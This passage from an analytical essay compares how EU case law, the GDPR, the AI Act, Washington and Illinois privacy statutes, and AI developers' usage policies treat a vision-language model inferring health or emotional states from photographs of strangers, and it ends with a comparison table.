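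The Court of Justice of the European Union extended the special categories of personal data to inferences in case C-184/20, decided on 1 August 2022. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the head of a publicly funded organisation to file a declaration of interests, including his partner's name, for publication online. The name was not sensitive in itself, but readers could deduce his sexual orientation from it. The Court held that publishing data that can indirectly reveal sexual orientation counts as processing special-category data.

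This ruling applies the rules for an inference to the data it is drawn from, an approach that Nissenbaum and colleagues consider unworkable as a general principle. It is hard to apply to photographs. Under the GDPR's recitals, a photograph is not automatically special-category biometric data, but a picture of a man in a wheelchair arguably reveals something about his health to anyone who sees it. It is unclear whether a chatbot's operator needs an exception as soon as it receives such a picture or only once its model infers something about his health.

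The answer "She may be pregnant" is a clearer case because it explicitly concerns health. In a 2023 case about Meta, C-252/21, the Court held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, so an operator could not defend the answer by showing that the guess was wrong. European law thus covers the false inferences that Mainz's principle leaves out.

An operator might instead rely on the exception for data that a person has manifestly made public. In the 2023 case, the Court held that the person must have deliberately chosen to make the data available to the general public. The woman on the platform did not choose to announce a pregnancy by sitting on a bench, and the newspaper, not the runner, published the runner's picture. In 2024, in the privacy campaigner Max Schrems's case against Meta, the Court also held that a man who mentions his sexual orientation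 at a public event does not by doing so allow a social network to process other data about it. These rulings come close to Rumbold and Wilson's view that nobody waives a right by accident.

Other exceptions do depend on context. They cover explicit consent, care by health professionals with a duty of secrecy, and protecting the life of someone who cannot consent. The last might apply to a runner who has collapsed, but not to one who can still answer questions. The GDPR also exempts purely personal activities, which may protect the man if he keeps the answer to himself, but this exemption does not cover the company whose chatbot he uses.

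In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR, including an exception for sensitive data that remains in an AI system despite its developer's efforts to avoid it. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, these amendments were still under negotiation in summer 2026. The AI Omnibus made only a narrow change to the treatment of sensitive data, letting a wider range of companies process it when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

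### Washington and Illinois

In the United States, Washington State's My Health My Data Act of 2023 defines consumer health data to include information that a company derives from non-health data, for instance by machine learning, and defines collecting to include inferring. A company needs the person's consent to make such an inference, unless it is necessary for a product or service that person requested. The runner could therefore ask a chatbot about her own symptoms, but a stranger's request would not justify an inference about her. Target's pregnancy predictions would fall under the same rule.

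The Washington law's approach is close to Nissenbaum's position that a conclusion needs its own justification, whatever its source. But the law does not protect people acting as employees, and employment is one of the relationships in which the European ban is strictest.

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 bases its rules on the technology used. A company needs a written release before it collects a scan of someone's face geometry, whether the scan is for unlocking a phone or diagnosing an illness. The law excludes photographs, though judges have applied it to face scans that software makes from photographs. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the law does not cover numerical "face signatures" that cannot identify anyone. It probably also does not cover a VLM that guesses from a woman's posture that she is pregnant, even though that guess may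 be sensitive.

### What developers prohibit

In June 2022, before these European rules existed, Microsoft announced that it would withdraw features of its Face service that inferred emotional states, along with others that estimated attributes such as age and gender. It cited the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are, the difficulty of generalising across regions and groups, and privacy. It made an exception for one purpose, accessibility, in tools such as Seeing AI, its app for blind people.

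OpenAI faced this problem with a general model when it let ChatGPT users ask about pictures. In its system card for GPT-4V, published in September 2023, it warned of "ungrounded inferences", conclusions that the information the user provides does not justify. It said it had added refusals for most requests for sensitive traits and that the model was not fit for medical use. Whether an inference is grounded depends on the evidence, so a well-supported guess about a stranger's illness would be grounded but could still be inappropriate under CI.

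Later policies borrow from European law. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit inferring people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. This is nearly the AI Act's wording. The policies also prohibit classifying people by personal traits or biometric data to infer sensitive attributes. Anthropic's 2024 usage policy had the same exceptions but prohibited emotion recognition systems in every setting. Microsoft's code of conduct for its AI services prohibits inferring emotional states from characteristics such as facial expressions.

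Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bans monitoring people without their consent and using personal or biometric data without legally required consent. It also requires human supervision of automated decisions that could seriously harm people's rights in fields such as employment, healthcare and insurance. It does not single out emotions. The fields it lists resemble Nissenbaum's contexts, but the supervision requirement covers only decisions, so it would not stop a model from answering a user who is just curious about the health or emotions of someone in a photograph.

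These policies mainly cover what customers may do. Anthropic also published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, which describes how the models themselves should behave. It lists privacy among the values to weigh and suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message, then choosing the response that would be best across all of them. Of the developers' documents, it comes closest to evaluating an answer as a policy for everyone who asks, but it does not specify which norms apply to information about a stranger's health.

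### One question under every rule

Suppose someone uploads the marathon photograph and asks, "Is she depressed?" Answering would violate CI whether the user is her employer or a curious stranger. The table shows how the other rules would probably apply, assuming each law covers the people and companies involved.

| Rule | Her employer asks | A curious stranger asks |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Probably a banned use | No duty on the stranger |
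| GDPR | Health data, so the employer needs an exception | The stranger may be exempt, but the chatbot's operator needs an exception |
| Washington | The operator needs her consent | The operator needs her consent |
| Illinois | Applies only if software scans her face geometry | The same |
| OpenAI | Prohibited | Prohibited if depression counts as a sensitive attribute |
| Anthropic (2024) | Prohibited if the use amounts to emotion recognition | Unclear for a single question |
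| Google | Depends on whether the law requires consent | The same |
| Microsoft | Prohibited if the answer relies on her expression | The same |

Most of these rules lead to the same verdict as CI on the employer, but often for a different reason. The difference matters if he asks instead whether she has heat illness. The AI Act's ban and the policies on emotion then no longer apply, but the GDPR and the Washington law still do, because they protect health data. The verdict under CI also stays the same, because the employer is still the wrong recipient.

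If the first-aid volunteer asks about heat illness, CI favours an answer. The AI Act does not prohibit one, since heat illness is not an emotion. The GDPR is stricter than CI here because its rule is based on the type of data. The operator would be processing health data about a woman who may be well enough to give or refuse consent, so the exception for saving lives would not clearly apply.

Saying "She is crying" raises few problems under most of these rules, because it reports a visible expression. An operator that wants to comply everywhere without checking who its users are therefore has a legal reason, as well as practical ones, to prefer description to inference. The curious stranger, whose request about heat illness was the hardest case for CI, also has the fewest legal duties, so any limit on what he learns will come mainly from the company that answers him.
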